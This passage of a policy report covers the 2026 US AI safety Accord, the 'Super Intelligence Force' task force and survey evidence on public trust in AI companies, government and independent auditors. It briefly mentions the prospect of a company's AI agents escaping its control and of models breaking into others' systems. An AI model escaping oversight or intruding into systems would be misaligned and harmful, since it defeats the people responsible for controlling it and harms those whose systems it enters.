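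The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety were in trouble before anyone signed the Accord. Early on the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. The Accord can't have caused that deadlock, though its timing invites the suspicion that the companies wanted to head off a law, as companies sometimes do with voluntary promises. It could still make the next attempt harder, because a senator who opposes mandatory audits can now reply that the leading companies have already agreed to audits of their own.

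### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. His post, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, presented the task force as a sequel to the Accord, in which companies had "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People".

The Super Intelligence Force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would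 consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is a wider range of groups than signed the Accord.

Clayton has never worked in the technology industry, but he has experience with government supervision of private overseers. From 2017 to 2020 he chaired the SEC, which supervised FINRA and the body that inspects company auditors. Under him the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, according to Financial Express. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes his stance at the SEC as largely pro-business, except toward the young cryptocurrency industry.

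In his first public remarks on the new job, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," arguing that a country in the lead can deal with the dangers better. This may be true of threats from foreign governments, but being first helps less when an American company's own agents escape its control, because the pressure to release models quickly can leave less time to find such faults. Huang, who signed the Accord for Nvidia, also advises the president on AI, so at least one company that made the pledge has a say in how the White House treats it.

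The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. According to STL.News, the group is also to review how companies now report break-ins and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

Compulsory incident reports would fill one of the Accord's largest gaps, though existing powers may not be enough to require them. The FTC can demand documents in an investigation, but Congress would probably have to create a standing duty for every developer to report incidents within days.

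### What outsiders can check this time

If researchers repeat the 2025 study for the Accord, some of the commitments will be easier to score. Whether a company has hired an outside auditor or has a board committee for AI safety is a yes-or-no question, unlike whether it has advanced privacy. Listed companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, already publish the members of their main board committees, so outsiders could look up a director's shareholdings and business ties.

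A failure to keep the promise about hacking can also become public, because the victim may notice the break-in and disclose it, as Hugging Face did in July. The 2023 commitments covered testing models' hacking abilities but did not include a promise that the models would stay out of other people's systems.

These are modest gains. Whether a company has an auditor is the easiest fact to check but one of the least informative, since the company could hire a lenient firm, give it only a week and never publish the report. The first two layers are no easier to verify than the promises about model weights were in 2023. Researchers would again have to score a company zero if it disclosed nothing, without knowing whether its controls were poor or just undisclosed.

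The companies could fix much of this without waiting for Congress. Each could publish its auditor's name and fee, what the auditor had access to, and a summary of the auditor's conclusions that leaves out details useful to attackers. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already disclose their financial auditors' names, fees and opinions to shareholders every year.

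## What surveys show about public trust in companies and their proposals

In June 2026, just over two weeks after OpenAI published its plan for a federal law, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the rules AI companies were proposing. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 43 per cent thought the proposals mainly served the companies and 9 per cent thought they mainly protected the public. Another 15 per cent saw the two motives as equal, and 33 per cent were unsure or felt they knew too little to say.

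The question began with the statement "AI companies have proposed regulations for the AI industry" and asked respondents which view best matched their own. The most popular answer was that the proposals are "primarily designed to benefit the companies" and would do so "by shaping regulations in ways that favor established players and block competition". The opposite answer was that they are "primarily designed to protect the public", because the companies are "genuinely trying to prevent harm from AI".

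The first answer describes only one kind of self-interest. Respondents who worried more about weak rules, as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did, had no answer that matched their concern, and many probably chose the first one anyway. The 43 per cent is therefore a better measure of general suspicion than of concern for start-ups.

Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, at 53 per cent, compared with 39 per cent of people over 65. Older people were also more often unsure. Among respondents who named a motive, the figures were about 71 and 64 per cent, which halves the age gap.

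Verasight also asked, "To what extent do you support or oppose each of the following AI regulations?" It listed three:

- requiring companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems", which 89 per cent supported;
- requiring them to have those systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", which 89 per cent supported;
- giving the federal government "the authority to block the release of an AI system" if someone finds that it poses a risk, which 81 per cent supported.

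Verasight's July summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), gives the last figure as 80 per cent, a difference due to rounding. Strong support was 55, 53 and 45 per cent.

These questions had no "not sure" option, so some of the 89 per cent who supported published test results probably had no settled view. When asked about the companies' motives, a third of all respondents chose "not sure". If the same share would have done so here, and all of them had been counted as supporters, support would fall to 56 per cent, still five times the 11 per cent who were opposed.

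Other pollsters got similar results when they asked people to accept a drawback or choose between options. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent opposed it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies, and mandatory standards beat every alternative. The institute favours regulation, but Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found much the same.

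### Who should write the rules and test the models

In 2025, Gallup asked Americans separate questions about writing safety rules and testing AI systems. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 54 per cent wanted the government to write rules for AI companies, and 53 per cent wanted companies to write shared rules together. Respondents could choose both. Only 16 per cent wanted each company to write its own rules, the way safety frameworks began.

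The 53 per cent figure is the closest measure in these surveys of support for an industry body like Google's FARO, but it is rough because the question did not mention who would fund the body, supervise it or punish a member. On testing, 72 per cent of respondents wanted independent experts to do it, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent the companies. Many Americans would apparently let companies help write the rules but would not leave them to check their own compliance.

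Anthropic commissioned the largest survey, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June, two days after its proposals for federal law, and pointed readers to those proposals. That timing gave it an interest in showing demand for regulation. But it had no obvious reason to understate trust in AI companies, and only 15 per cent of respondents trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

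| Question | Companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should test AI systems before release? (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 37% | 48% | 72% |
| Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? (Anthropic, 2025) | 15% | 20% (federal) | 43% |
| Whom do you trust more to judge whether a model is safe? (Verasight, 2026) | 14% (Anthropic) | 30% | Not offered |
| Who should have the final say in a safety dispute? (Verasight, 2026) | 15% | 49% | Not offered |

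Public support for the government depends partly on which other options a survey offers. Verasight emphasised that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety, a result from a question that compared only those two. Anthropic's survey also included independent experts, who received more than twice as much support as the federal government, and the government led the companies by only five points.

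Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a separate yearly series with Bentley University, found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent. The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it is weaker evidence about frontier developers than Quinnipiac's finding that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

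### Why people want a regulator they doubt

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Yet 71 per cent of respondents to Anthropic's survey wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 68 per cent of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 per cent thought it had done too much.

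A large group of people both doubt the government and want it involved. The two shares, 67 and 71 per cent, add up to 138, so at least 38 per cent of people must hold both views if the surveys describe the same public. That figure is approximate because the surveys took place about three months apart and worded their questions differently.

Some of the doubt is about who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the February results with those from 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

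| Little or no confidence in | All adults, 2024 | All adults, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

After Trump returned to the White House, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government. But more than half of each party lacked confidence in both years, even when its own president was in office, so partisanship doesn't fully explain the low confidence.

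People may also want a regulator because they distrust companies. Verasight's results support this, since three times as many people wanted the government to have the final say as wanted companies to have it. Pew found that more people lacked confidence in the government than in companies, but this may not contradict Verasight's results because Pew asked about a different job for each. Someone may expect companies to behave tolerably and still expect Congress to write a poor law. Anthropic asked the same question about both, and the government's five-point lead looks too small to explain why 71 per cent wanted it involved.

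People may also doubt the government because it has done so little, and those people would probably want more regulation. Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans in Pew's survey, and they were also more likely to tell Annenberg that the government had done too little (80 per cent, compared with 58 per cent of Republicans). This pattern fits the explanation, but it compares groups from two surveys, so it cannot show how any one person reasons.

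Many respondents may want the government to require safety checks without wanting officials to carry them out. That would explain why independent experts do so well, and why slightly more of Verasight's respondents supported outside review than a federal power to block releases. It also fits another of Anthropic's results. When respondents chose three measures that would best make AI serve humanity, 47 per cent included making companies legally liable for harm, and 29 per cent included independent watchdogs with real power. A person can support a lawsuit or an outside test without believing that a federal agency understands AI. This explanation fits more of the data than the others here, although none of these surveys asked people directly whether it was their reason.

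Ignorance of AI is a less convincing explanation for the public's distrust. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a digest of polls from a group that campaigns against corporate power, cites an earlier Pew study of AI experts and the public. In that study, 55 per cent of the experts and 59 per cent of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Of the experts, 56 per cent worried more about too little regulation than too much.

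Heavy AI users are somewhat more relaxed, but most still want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63 per cent of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71 per cent of non-users. Anthropic looked at the 6 per cent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did, yet 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved.

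### The missing experiment on who oversees AI

An experiment could measure how much public support for a safety test depends on who runs it. Researchers would describe the same test to four random groups, telling one that the developer runs it, another that an industry body does, a third that independent experts do and a fourth that a government agency does. Any large difference in support between the groups would come from the choice of overseer. With 400 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect differences of about seven points or more.

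Good evidence of this kind still seems to be missing for frontier AI. Verasight ran a randomized experiment, but it varied whether a politician was named. Half the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 per cent with Sanders's name and 69 per cent without it. This gap is about as large as chance alone could produce between groups of roughly 845 people, so naming Sanders may have made no difference.

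The Gallup and Anthropic surveys show how people rank several overseers side by side, but a real plan usually proposes only one. People who prefer independent experts in a ranking might still accept an industry body if it were the only overseer proposed, or might turn against it once they learned who funded it.

### Polls taken after the Accord

Quinnipiac released its poll on 30 September, the day after Trump and the companies signed the Accord, but conducted the interviews on 24–27 September, according to the Korean journalist 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The 74 per cent who distrusted AI executives were therefore not reacting to the Accord.

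A Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from 30 September to 5 October surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, according to VietTimes' *60% cử tri Mỹ cho rằng chính quyền Trump xem nhẹ* (2026). CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 57 per cent of those voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. Stricter government regulation was supported by 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans. About 62 per cent thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

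In an Associated Press-NORC poll published on 8 October, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either political party was better at handling AI (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier. The Accord may have contributed to this change, but so may other news about AI in those weeks or chance differences between the two samples. The question was also about AI as a whole, so someone could answer more favourably because they liked chatbots better and still want AI laboratories to be inspected.

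The voluntary pledge evidently did not satisfy most voters who wanted regulation. It is harder to say whether it reassured anyone, because that would require asking the same people about the companies before and after the signing and checking whether they had heard of the pledge.

### Trust outside the United States

Americans doubt their government more than people in some other regions do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, found that people in Southeast Asia consistently trusted their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. These differences may reflect how people see their governments in general as much as anything those governments have done about AI.

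British opinion resembles American opinion more closely. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed about 3,500 UK adults in late 2024. They found that 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier, and 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of AI products that posed a risk of serious harm. Verasight's similar question mentioned only "a risk", which could be small, so the British figure is not evidence of stronger support for regulation.

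### How much respondents knew

Few of Verasight's respondents are likely to have read the companies' plans, since Anthropic's was only eight days old when the survey began. The question about motives did not mention any company or proposal. It measured what people thought of AI companies writing rules in general, and they might have answered differently about a particular plan.

Many respondents to Verasight's survey knew little about Anthropic. Only 51 per cent had heard of Claude, the company's chatbot. When asked whether Anthropic or the government was the better judge of a model's safety, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight did not explain in the published question which situation it meant. Thirty per cent chose the government, which was a majority of those who gave an opinion but not of the full sample.

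Support for "independent" review is especially hard to interpret because none of the questions defined the term. Verasight's 89 per cent could include people who pictured a government laboratory and people who pictured an auditor the developer chooses and pays, so both supporters and critics of the Accord could cite the figure.

Wording can appear to reverse public opinion. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states and 33 per cent were unsure. But according to Public Citizen, a May 2025 poll of likely voters by Echelon Insights for the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that they trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Both results may be right, because people can want a national law and still doubt that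 Congress will write a good one. Companies that want federal pre-emption and governors who oppose it could therefore each cite a poll in their favour.

Public Citizen's digest also shows how an interested group can mislead with accurate figures. It repeats Gallup's 2025 findings that 97 per cent of Americans want AI safety rules and 72 per cent want independent experts to run the tests. It omits the 53 per cent who wanted companies to write shared rules together, which would have weakened its argument against relying on the industry. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has ties to the industry, since the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it.

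### Distrust, daily use and votes

Americans are using AI more but don't trust the companies any more than before. About half of the adults Pew surveyed used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024, although Pew changed the question slightly. Yet 71 per cent expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

This use does not show that people trust the companies' safety work. The most common use in Pew's survey was searching for information, where a wrong answer often does little harm and the user can check it. Ordinary users have no way to confirm that a developer has tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Some people also use AI because their employer expects it. Still, people who keep using a product give its maker little commercial reason to change, whatever they tell pollsters.

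Support for regulation may not decide many votes either. Just after the November elections, Reuters and Ipsos asked what the Democrats should focus on in the new Congress. Truthout's *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump* reports that 52 per cent wanted them to focus on regulating AI and 19 per cent did not, but 67 per cent wanted them to focus on lowering health care costs. Reuters/Ipsos polling that month also found that 56 per cent of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26 per cent approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many of those who disapproved may have had other reasons to vote against his party.

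Annenberg's two surveys suggest that opinion moves faster when AI affects people's own neighbourhoods. Most respondents took part in both, which makes changes easier to detect. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of respondents who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.
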